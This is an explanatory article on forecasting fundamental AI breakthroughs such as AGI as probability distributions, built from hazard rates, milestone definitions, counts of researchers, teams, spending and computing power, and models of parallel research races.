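# Forecasting fundamental AI breakthroughs as probability distributions from research effort and resource trends

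## What a probabilistic forecast of a breakthrough says

A probabilistic forecast of a breakthrough gives, for each of a series of future dates, the chance that someone will have reached a stated technical goal by then. Nobody has reached the goal before, and the forecaster describes it precisely enough that observers can agree when somebody does. People make such forecasts about vaccines, fusion power and unsolved problems in mathematics. In artificial intelligence, the usual subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.

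Governments, companies and research funders want to know when a fundamental AI breakthrough will arrive. The answer they usually get is a single year, which leaves out most of the information they need.

### Two forecasts that share a date

Suppose that two forecasters consider the same breakthrough at the start of 2027. Both give it an even chance of happening by the end of 2036, ten years on. Their full forecasts, invented for this example, look like this:

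| Years from now | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | under 1% |
| 5 | 29% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 65% | 95% |
| 20 | 75% | over 99% |

Forecasts A and B could both be reported as "2036", but they differ in ways that matter for planning. A regulator that needs five years to write rules and train inspectors has a 29% chance of finishing too late if Forecast A is right, and a 5% chance if Forecast B is. If a university starts a twenty-year programme of preparatory research, the chance that the breakthrough will still lie ahead when the programme ends is one in four under Forecast A and almost zero under Forecast B.

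Each percentage in the table is the cumulative probability that the event has happened by a given date. The median date is when that probability reaches 50%. Some forecasts don't reach 50% within any useful span of time. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder then called Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of AGI from the record of comparable research efforts. His central estimate was about 20% by 2100, and he assigned some probability to AGI being impossible.

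The third basic quantity is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Forecast A has a constant hazard rate h of 0.0693 per year, or about 7%. To get from there to a cumulative probability, divide the time ahead into short slices. The chance of passing through one slice without a breakthrough is 1 minus h times the length of the slice. Multiplying these factors together gives the chance of passing through all of them, and as the slices shrink the product approaches exp(−ht). The chance that the breakthrough has happened by time t is therefore

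1 − exp(−ht).

For five years, ht is 0.0693 × 5 = 0.3465 and exp(−0.3465) is 0.707, so the chance is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, the 29% in the table. Adding 7% five times would give 35%, which is too high because it counts the later years even in cases where the breakthrough has already happened.

Forecast B is a bell curve centred on ten years with a standard deviation of three, and its hazard rate rises from about 3% a year at year five to about 27% a year at year ten. (When the hazard rate varies, the hazard added up over the whole period replaces ht.) If ten years pass without a breakthrough, someone who holds Forecast A would still give even odds of one within the next ten years, as at the start, while someone who holds Forecast B would give even odds of one within the next two.

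### What goes into the numbers

Research effort affects the forecast through the hazard rate. If more teams try, or the same teams can run more experiments, the chance of success per year should rise, unless the remaining problems get harder just as fast.

Forecasters use three kinds of information to set the probability of a breakthrough: effort counts (how many researchers and teams work on the goal), resource trends (how quickly money and computing power are growing), and measured technical progress (performance on a fixed test over time). Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who has been isolated since AI research began and has received only a yearly note of the inputs and the news that AGI has not arrived. This person doesn't know how close current systems are to AGI but can still make a forecast. Davidson does this by assuming that the chance of success per year, or per unit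 of effort, is constant but unknown.

Measured progress can show how far away a breakthrough is if forecasters know what level of progress it requires. The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts of AI milestones, originally used time horizon to place one milestone in its model of AI research. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. Resource trends have a different weakness, because some of the past growth in computing power came from companies moving existing chip capacity to AI, which they cannot keep doing.

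As of December 2026, measured AI progress is very fast, and AI does a growing share of AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research needs and that their ability is becoming harder to measure. In METR's original plot, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that models at Anthropic, a leading AI company, are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part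 because AI helps with the research. Models' judgement lags behind, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful, Newsroom America also reported. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

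### Defining the event

A forecaster must define success before any of these measurements can yield a forecast. The phrase "AI timelines" covers a wide range of events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart, so two people who give different dates may not disagree.

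Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that match any human at "virtually any cognitive task" without costing more than a person would. The cost condition excludes a system that matches a physicist at a thousand times the salary, and anyone can check it by comparing prices. "Virtually any" is harder to check because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that existing AI should already count as AGI. Observers will probably argue for a long time about when this milestone was reached, and agree on the date only to within several years.

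One of the two other milestones in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is Automated Coder, which is AI good enough that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company will ever face that choice, but its staff can say which they would choose, and OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question in the survey for *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the best current models instead of the older GPT-5.2, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Automated Coder would require an answer of 100% of headcount. The scales differ somewhat, because OpenAI asked about researchers rather than software engineers, and the alternative was an older model rather than no AI at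 all. Still, a company could ask its engineers the exact question every quarter. Insiders could therefore recognise Automated Coder at about the time it arrived, while outsiders would have to rely on what the company chose to publish.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This sets a higher bar than Davidson's definition by specifying top experts, but the short definition has no cost clause. Head-to-head trials could establish that AI meets the bar one field at a time. Where success is slow to appear or hard to score, as in choosing a research direction, judges will disagree and may not reach a verdict until well after AI has met the bar.

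A dispute over a forecast can be entirely about the time between milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They relied heavily on METR's findings at Anthropic. Tadepalli objects that those findings concern only AI research. People who expect a long wait for TED-AI typically think the obstacle is collecting data in other domains, and METR's evidence has no bearing on that.

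The last candidate is a new learning method as important as the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind today's language models. Forecasters rely on events of this type. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), most of the scenarios with fully automated AI research before 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. But a method's importance becomes clear only after other researchers have built on it and found its limits. A forecaster could instead count, for example, any method that most leading companies adopt within three years of publication and that cuts the computation needed for a given level of performance tenfold. This rule gives the breakthrough a date, but only some years later. It also makes the hazard rate hard to apply, because the hazard rate assumes that the event has not happened yet, and nobody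 can be sure of that when the paper may already be out.

A probability assigned to a vague prediction has no clear meaning, but the prediction can sometimes be made specific enough to test. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a claim that events could prove or refute, and gives it a probability of about 6%.

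Even a definition with a number in it can leave room for argument. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. To meet it, the company must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's own work rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Early in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, read the public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently met it already. Because expected progress counts, Anthropic's own forecasts could decide whether the threshold is met. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR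 found most informative. Even full data on speed would leave the cause open to dispute. Tadepalli thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains roughly as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does.

### Forecasts that hold only under a condition

Many published dates are conditional. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues announced that their forecasts were "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow AI down, for example. Before then, their documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Their November forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

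A planner usually wants the unconditional chance of a milestone. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of being reached by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The unconditional chance is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.38, or 38%. Quoting the 50% without its condition overstates the forecast by 12 percentage points.

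A slowdown is a real possibility. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, Fortune (2026) reported. Such calls are likely to grow stronger as AI improves. The formula needs the chance of arrival among futures in which no slowdown occurs, and those may disproportionately be futures in which progress was too slow to alarm anyone. "As fast as is technically feasible" instead describes how soon the milestone could come if everyone pressed ahead regardless, so using that figure in the formula would probably give too high an answer. If a slowdown does occur, nobody will be able to score the conditional forecast.

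### How wide the distribution should be

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argues that nearly everyone should hold "broad timelines", a distribution that covers both early and late arrival. One reason is that well-informed people from different fields still disagree, so anyone with a narrow range must assume that most of the others understand the question less well. Another is that forecasters publicly associated with one date often hold wide distributions. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In the forecast that Ord examined, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at the level of top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away.

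Kokotajlo's numbers support the second reason well. The first is weaker than it looks, because some of the spread among experts comes from their forecasting different things. Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, while others are forecasting the replacement of remote workers. Pooling their dates would mix disagreement about AI with differences in definition. But recent experience suggests that even careful forecasters keep their ranges too narrow. In November Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by that month. If they have read the report correctly, their distributions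 put too little probability on large speed-ups happening early.

Ord offered several rough markers for transformative AI: it could take over from humanity, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the pace of technological progress. He compared the situation to hikers climbing towards a cloud, who are right to rope themselves together before they reach it even though it has no sharp edge. One critic objected that the markers could be reached at very different times and that each is vague. People might argue for years over whether AI could take over, and no one can easily tell the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed. Ord answered that he knew of no crisp definition that would serve his purpose, which is to estimate the deadline for preparations. Using a measurable event, such as AI being able to replace 99% of current remote jobs, would require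 a second forecast of how that event relates to the deadline. The date would also depend on the last few jobs, some of which people may reserve for humans for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

Ord's answer is reasonable for planning, but the critic has a stronger case when a forecast is meant to be checked, because nobody can score a prediction unless people agree on when the event happened. Ord grants that such concepts become much less useful as we get close to them, and he says we have already entered the vague boundary around AGI.

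Other readers accepted the wide distribution but disagreed about how to act on it. One argued that most people should still focus on early arrival, because fewer others are preparing for it and conditions would be closer to today's. Ord thinks this undervalues slow projects. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he forecasts a 20% chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

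One suggestion for explaining a forecast to non-specialists, such as government ministers, is to give the three dates when the cumulative probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. For Forecast A, these are about 4, 10 and 20 years from now, and for Forecast B, about 8, 10 and 12.

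## Counting researchers, teams, money and computing power

A forecaster must measure research effort before basing a hazard rate on it. Nobody keeps a census of AI researchers, and the leading companies publish little about who does what. The growth rates of the available measures also vary widely, with some growing by less than 10% a year and others more than doubling.

### How many people work on AI

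For *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson found no source that directly reported the growth rate of the AI research workforce, so he used conference attendance, numbers of papers and occasional estimates of the number of researchers. These implied growth of 3% to 21% a year. He chose about 11%, the average growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over the previous twenty years. With his other central assumptions unchanged, 3% growth gives a 3.2% chance of AGI by 2036, 11% growth gives 7.9%, and 21% growth gives 11%.

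Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, reports that AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. They grew by 8.8% a year on average, but by only 6.3% in 2024. Using the 8.8% average in Davidson's calculation would lower his estimate from 7.9% to about 7%.

But paper counts mostly measure university research. Companies wrote 11.5% of the 2024 papers whose authors' affiliations are known, yet they built over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. They produced 19 of the hundred most-cited papers in 2022 and only 6 in 2024, while they were hiring fast, so they are probably publishing less of what they find. Paper counts therefore understate the growth of research at the companies most likely to reach AGI.

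Conference attendance has other faults. The large AI conferences drew about 101,000 attendees in 2025, but someone who went to three of them is counted three times. Online meetings also distort the trend. Attendance at ICML, one of the largest conferences, jumped in 2021, probably because it was online that year.

A database of individuals avoids the double counting. Stanford HAI uses one from the company Zeki, which identifies people by their papers, datasets and models. It lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, and about 523,000 across the 21 countries for which Stanford HAI gives figures. China is missing, although it publishes more AI papers than any other country. The list is also much too broad for a forecast of AGI because it includes, for example, many people who apply AI to healthcare.

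Company staff counts are a closer measure of the people who might build AGI. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or by a factor of 2.7 per year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's securities filing. The Information reported that the workforce had earlier grown from 85 to 300 in less than a year.

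These totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. *AI companies*, a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers full-time permanent staff where possible. Epoch AI warns that comparisons between companies are inexact, because many OpenAI employees do support work that falls outside the AI division at Google, and companies differ in how much they outsource. Even OpenAI's total is uncertain, because market research firms have put it at about twice the figure in press reports. Job advertisements show which roles a company wants to fill, but not how many researchers it already employs.

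The choice of measure can affect the forecast more than all its other assumptions. Davidson treats each 1% rise in total researcher-years as one trial. If a workforce grows at a steady rate, its accumulated researcher-years eventually grow at the same rate, so 11% annual growth produces about 10 trials a year. Growth of 8.8% produces 8 or 9, and growth at Anthropic's pace would produce about 100.

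Applying Anthropic's rate to the whole field would be a mistake, because hiring a researcher from a rival adds nothing to the world's total. A forecaster could reasonably count only the leading companies if nobody else can reach the milestone. The forecaster should then also count past researcher-years only from those companies, and re-estimate the chance per trial, because Davidson set his for a field growing at an ordinary pace.

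### How many teams are trying

In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every active AGI project. He searched technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists. The institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* reports the result, 45 projects in 30 countries. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, found 72 projects in 37 countries.

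Almost all of this apparent 60% growth came from better searching. For the 2020 survey, the researchers also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Crunchbase, a database of companies, and followed up suggestions from readers. With this wider search, they found that 70 projects had been active in 2017. Since then, 13 of those had closed and 15 new ones had opened, so the true increase over three years was two projects, or 3%. A forecaster should check that two team counts came from the same search before inferring a trend from them.

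The count depends as much on the inclusion rules as on the search. A project had to be working towards AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and computer emulation of a brain qualified. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups working only on supporting technology, such as hardware or safety mechanisms. They listed separately the projects that announced a focus on AGI but did little visible work on it. The largest of the remaining 72 projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain projects based in Lausanne. The researchers regard 72 as a lower bound because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English.

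Both surveys are now out of date, and neither includes Anthropic, founded in 2021. A forecaster can get a rough recent count from the number of organisations that release notable models, which was at least 20 in 2025 by Stanford HAI's figures. OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together about 44% of the year's 95. Counting models gives more weight to companies that release many versions, and either count would miss a company that stopped releasing models to concentrate on the breakthrough.

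Which teams to count depends on the event being forecast. A small, unknown group could publish the next learning method as important as the transformer, so a forecast of that event should include academic groups and start-ups. Automated Coder will probably come from one of the few companies with the most computing power, so five to ten teams is a more sensible count for that forecast.

### When two teams count as one

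Two teams are separate attempts to the extent that something could stop one without stopping the other. A forecaster can check this by comparing their methods, staff, data and supply of computing power.

The leading laboratories all train large language models built on the transformer and then improve them with further training. If this approach can't produce AGI, having five laboratories instead of one won't help. Their methods may differ in important details, but outsiders can rarely see them. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

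Staff carry ideas between laboratories, so the laboratories' efforts are not fully independent. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 publicly reported moves between five laboratories from January 2025 to late August 2026, and the true number is certainly higher. The older surveys show the same problem on a larger scale. Many of the 72 projects shared staff or a parent organisation, or collaborated with each other, so they amounted to fewer than 72 independent attempts.

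Laboratories also train on much the same public text. Stanford HAI cites a projection that this supply will run out between 2026 and 2032, and there is no firm evidence yet that AI-generated text can fully replace it in the first stage of training. A laboratory with a good private source of data might keep making progress while the others stalled.

The laboratories are least independent in their supply of computing power. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a blockade of Taiwan would slow all the laboratories at once. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from the same few cloud companies, and rivals sometimes rent from each other. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from xAI,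 another leading developer.

The laboratories still amount to more than one attempt, because they choose different experiments and one may avoid an engineering mistake that holds back another. For a milestone that current methods can probably reach, counting five laboratories as two or three independent attempts seems to me a reasonable rule of thumb, though it is a judgement that no data directly supports. For a milestone that needs a new approach, the right number is closer to one. In that case, a brain-emulation project might add more independence than a sixth language-model laboratory, even if the project's own chance of success is small.

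### Spending and computing power

Financial figures are easier to find than staff figures, but money raised is a poor measure of effort because much of it may be unspent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion when it filed to go public. Its commitments to buy computing power, roughly $800 billion, are also a poor measure of current effort because they cover use planned for future years.

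Actual spending is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, so a forecaster who counts only people leaves out the larger part of the budget.

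A dollar buys different amounts of computing power at different times. Newer chips do more work for the money, while a shortage in early 2026 pushed rental prices up by about 30%. For this reason forecasters often count chips directly, using Nvidia's H100 as the unit. The electrical power of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, from about 103,000 H100 equivalents to 1.74 million, because the chips improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five laboratories at the end of 2025:

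| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how these companies divide their chips between AI laboratories and other uses, such as choosing which posts to show on Instagram.

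These totals also include the computing power that serves customers. OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and research had a larger share in 2024. Its total capacity grew 4.5-fold during 2025. If the 2024 research share was 70%, a figure invented for this example, research capacity would have grown only 3.2-fold, from about 270,000 to 870,000 H100 equivalents. A forecast that used the total would overstate the growth in research effort.

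The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. The laboratories can therefore still grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but not for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of world capacity and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world total. To keep quadrupling their computing power, they would then need annual investment to more than double each year, starting from about $1 trillion. Unless AI has greatly accelerated the economy by then, a forecast that extends into the 2030s should assume slower growth in computing power.

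### Whether more effort brings more progress

Progress has not usually sped up in proportion to the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures research productivity as a technology's rate of improvement divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, which is research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. The density of components on computer chips kept growing at about 35% a year from the early 1970s, but maintaining that rate came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. Across the US economy, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

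Chips would presumably have improved more slowly without the extra researchers. But a forecaster who sees the number of AI researchers double shouldn't automatically double the hazard rate. Davidson allows for this by counting percentage increases in total researcher-years, so a steadily growing field has the same number of trials every year. He raises the forecast only to the extent that AI research grows faster than research normally does. His benchmark for normal growth is 4.3% a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014. With a benchmark of 8.6%, at the top of the range for individual fields, his central estimated probability of AGI by 2036 falls from about 8% to 5.1%.

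*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compared patents in 28 technologies with how fast each technology improved. The number of patents predicted improvement poorly, but a measure of how often other inventors cited the patents soon after publication had a correlation of 0.76 with it. *Estimating Technology Performance Improvement Rates by Mining Patent Data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) studied 30 technologies and found that the best predictor was how central a technology's patents were in the network of citations. Both results suggest that the influence of research matters more than its volume, though the samples are small.

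AI patent counts can be misleading. China granted about 98,000 AI patents in 2024, and the United States granted about 16,000. Yet US patents receive over half of all citations to AI patents, and US organisations released 50 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30. Stanford HAI cautions that citations are a disputed measure of technological impact.

New ideas may spread less easily in very large fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers each year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and new papers became less likely to displace earlier work. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it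 published 100,000.

AI researchers now publish far more than that, but the measured performance of AI systems has improved very quickly. Citations show what researchers pay attention to, and a field's technology can advance while its most famous papers stay the same. The finding is therefore more relevant to forecasting a new learning method, which other researchers have to notice, than to forecasting steady improvement in existing models.

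Team size also matters for breakthroughs. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They called a work disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the work it built on. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. As team size rose from one to fifty, the disruptiveness of papers fell by about 70 percentiles. Part of the difference may arise because small and large teams choose different problems, so splitting up a large team wouldn't necessarily produce more breakthroughs.

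A small team can also work inside a large company. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, using Google's computing power. To forecast a new learning method, a forecaster should try to count small groups with enough computing power to test unusual ideas, whether at universities or inside the leading companies. Company headcount is a poor measure of how many such groups exist. Spending on research computing is the better measure for a milestone that could be reached with more computing power and engineering. Headcounts are becoming less informative as AI agents take on more of the work.

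Since no single count is reliable, the forecaster should calculate the probability under several and report the range. In Davidson's calculation, 7% annual growth in the number of researchers gives a 6.0% chance of AGI by 2036, and 16% growth gives 9.7%. His starting assumption about how difficult AGI is to develop affects the result more. At 11% growth, the range of starting assumptions he considers plausible gives probabilities from 3.3% to 13%. While that assumption remains so uncertain, more precise headcounts would narrow the forecast only slightly.

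## From a number of teams to a chance of success

Forecasting from a count of teams requires a success rate for each team and a rule for combining the rates. The simplest rule assumes that every team has the same constant hazard rate and that one team's failure gives no information about another's chances. Neither assumption holds for AI, but the formula is easy to correct once it is understood.

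### The first success among many teams

If one team has a hazard rate of r per year, its chance of still having failed after t years is exp(−rt). For N independent teams, the chance that all of them have failed is N such factors multiplied together, or exp(−Nrt). The chance that at least one has succeeded is therefore

1 − exp(−Nrt).

If ten teams each have a 1% chance of a breakthrough per year and work for ten years, Nrt is 10 × 0.01 × 10 = 1, and the chance of a breakthrough is 1 − 0.368, or 63%. The group's hazard rate, Nr, is 10% a year, so the average wait for the first success is ten years, compared with a hundred years for a single team.

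The chance of success depends only on the product Nrt, so twenty teams working for five years have the same chance as ten teams working for ten years. If AI assistance doubled every team's rate of success, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of teams.

When teams have different rates of success, the combined rate is their sum. This matters for AI, where projects differ enormously in size. Suppose one team has a rate of 5% a year and nine others have 0.2% each. The combined rate is 6.8% a year, and the chance of success within ten years is 49%, most of it due to the one large team.

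Each additional team raises the chance of success by less than the one before. In the example with equal teams, the first raises the ten-year chance by 9.5 percentage points, the eleventh by 3.5 and the twenty-first by 1.3. In most cases where the twenty-first team succeeds, another team would have succeeded anyway.

### When success takes several ideas

Many goals require more than one new idea. Suppose that k ideas are missing and that the teams together find the next one at rate Nr, whichever it is. The time until they have all k follows the Erlang distribution, which describes the total of k waiting times with the same average. Writing x for Nrt, the chance of having every idea by time t is

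1 − exp(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + xᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!).

The terms in the bracket, each multiplied by exp(−x), are the chances that the teams have found exactly none, exactly one, and so on up to k−1 ideas. With the same 1% rate and ten years as before, the results are:

| Ideas still missing | Ten teams | Twenty teams | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 2.2 times |
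| 3 | 8% | 32% | 4.0 times |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 7.5 times |

Doubling the number of teams multiplies the chance of success by the largest factor when success is unlikely. For small x the chance is roughly xᵏ/k!, so doubling x multiplies it by nearly 2ᵏ, or a factor of eight for three ideas. The gain in percentage points also matters when deciding where to send extra researchers. Here it is largest for two ideas (33 points) and only 12 points for four.

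The number of missing ideas also affects how the hazard rate changes over time. With one idea missing, it stays at 10% a year. With three missing, it starts at zero, reaches 2% after ten years and 5% after thirty, and slowly approaches 10%. The median wait is 7 years for one idea, 17 for two and 27 for three. These figures assume the forecaster can't see partial progress. If the first of three ideas arrives after four years and everyone recognises it, the forecast chance of success within the next ten years becomes 26%, the same as for two missing ideas.

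The calculation assumes that all the teams work on whichever ideas remain. If five teams work on one idea, five work on the other, and neither group helps the other after finishing, the ten-year chance of getting both ideas falls from 26% to 15%. If either idea alone is enough, the chance is 63% again.

The race to make synthetic human insulin in the 1970s fits this kind of model fairly well. According to Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, the drug company Eli Lilly organised the race in four stages. People thought each stage was technically feasible, but nobody knew how long each one would take.

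### Patent races and parallel projects

Economists use the many-teams formula to study competition between firms. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, considers identical firms that each pay for research with a random completion date. Each firm's hazard rate is constant, so the dates follow an exponential distribution. Spending more raises a firm's hazard rate, though with diminishing returns beyond some point, and the first firm to finish wins the whole prize. A firm's chance of having won by time t is its share of the total hazard rate multiplied by the chance that any firm has finished by then. In the example with ten teams, each has a 6.3% chance of winning within ten years, compared with 9.5% if it had no rivals.

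Each firm in this model spends less as more firms enter, because rivals make it less likely to win. The first success still comes earlier on average, but doubling the number of firms less than doubles the total rate. If each of twenty teams had a rate of 0.8% instead of 1%, the ten-year chance would be 80% rather than 86%. The leading AI companies have behaved differently so far, raising their spending steeply while competing. A forecaster should therefore check how spending per team has responded to competition before lowering the rate for each team.

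A more serious problem for AI is that these races are "memoryless", meaning that a firm's past research has no bearing on its current efforts (Doraszelski, 2003). A laboratory with ten years of experience has the same chance of success next year as a new one with the same budget. The Erlang model partly fixes this, since ideas already found bring the goal closer, but it still leaves out what researchers learn from experiments that don't produce one of the k ideas.

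The same arithmetic can help a single funder choose how many projects to run. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied this question for the US Air Force in the late 1950s. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects most clearly when the technical advance sought is large, when nobody knows which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

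Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through Nelson's best-known example, a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With a 40% chance it turns out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. If several prototypes are ready at once, the Air Force develops a good one if it has one. These assumptions give the following averages:

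| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Months to completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 58.0 | $90.0 million |
| 2 | 64% | 50.8 | $88.0 million |
| 3 | 78% | 46.5 | $90.8 million |
| 4 | 87% | 43.9 | $96.5 million |

The second prototype saves both time and money. The third saves about four months and the fourth fewer than three, at increasing cost. Nelson valued a month at $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. Scherer adds the option of building up to three prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. This costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months.

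In another of Scherer's calculations, each trial has a 1% chance of success, roughly as in the early search for a new drug. For one level of potential benefit, if all the trials must run in a single year, the most profitable plan has 108 trials and a 66% chance of success. (The many-teams formula gives the same answer, since 1 − exp(−1.08) is 0.66.) If the trials can be spread over four years, the most profitable plan allows up to 264 and has a 93% chance of success, because later trials go ahead only if earlier ones fail. A forecaster who assumes effort will stay at today's level may therefore underestimate the chance of eventual success if funders would respond to failure by trying more things.

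### What simultaneous discoveries reveal

Researchers sometimes make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. If discoveries arrive at random, the frequency of such cases helps us estimate how likely a discovery was to be missed altogether. The number of independent discoverers should then follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of random events when the average is known. For an average of one discoverer, the chances are 37% for none, 37% for exactly one, 18% for two and 8% for three or more. The 37% chance of no discoverer is the chance of failure in the example with ten teams.

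In a 1978 article, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that this distribution predicted almost all the variation in two older lists of multiple discoveries, according to his summary in *Select Publication Abstracts*. He later put the chance that nobody makes a given discovery at over one third, which implies an average of about one discoverer or slightly fewer. Unmade discoveries can't be counted, so he could only get this estimate by extending the fitted curve to zero discoverers.

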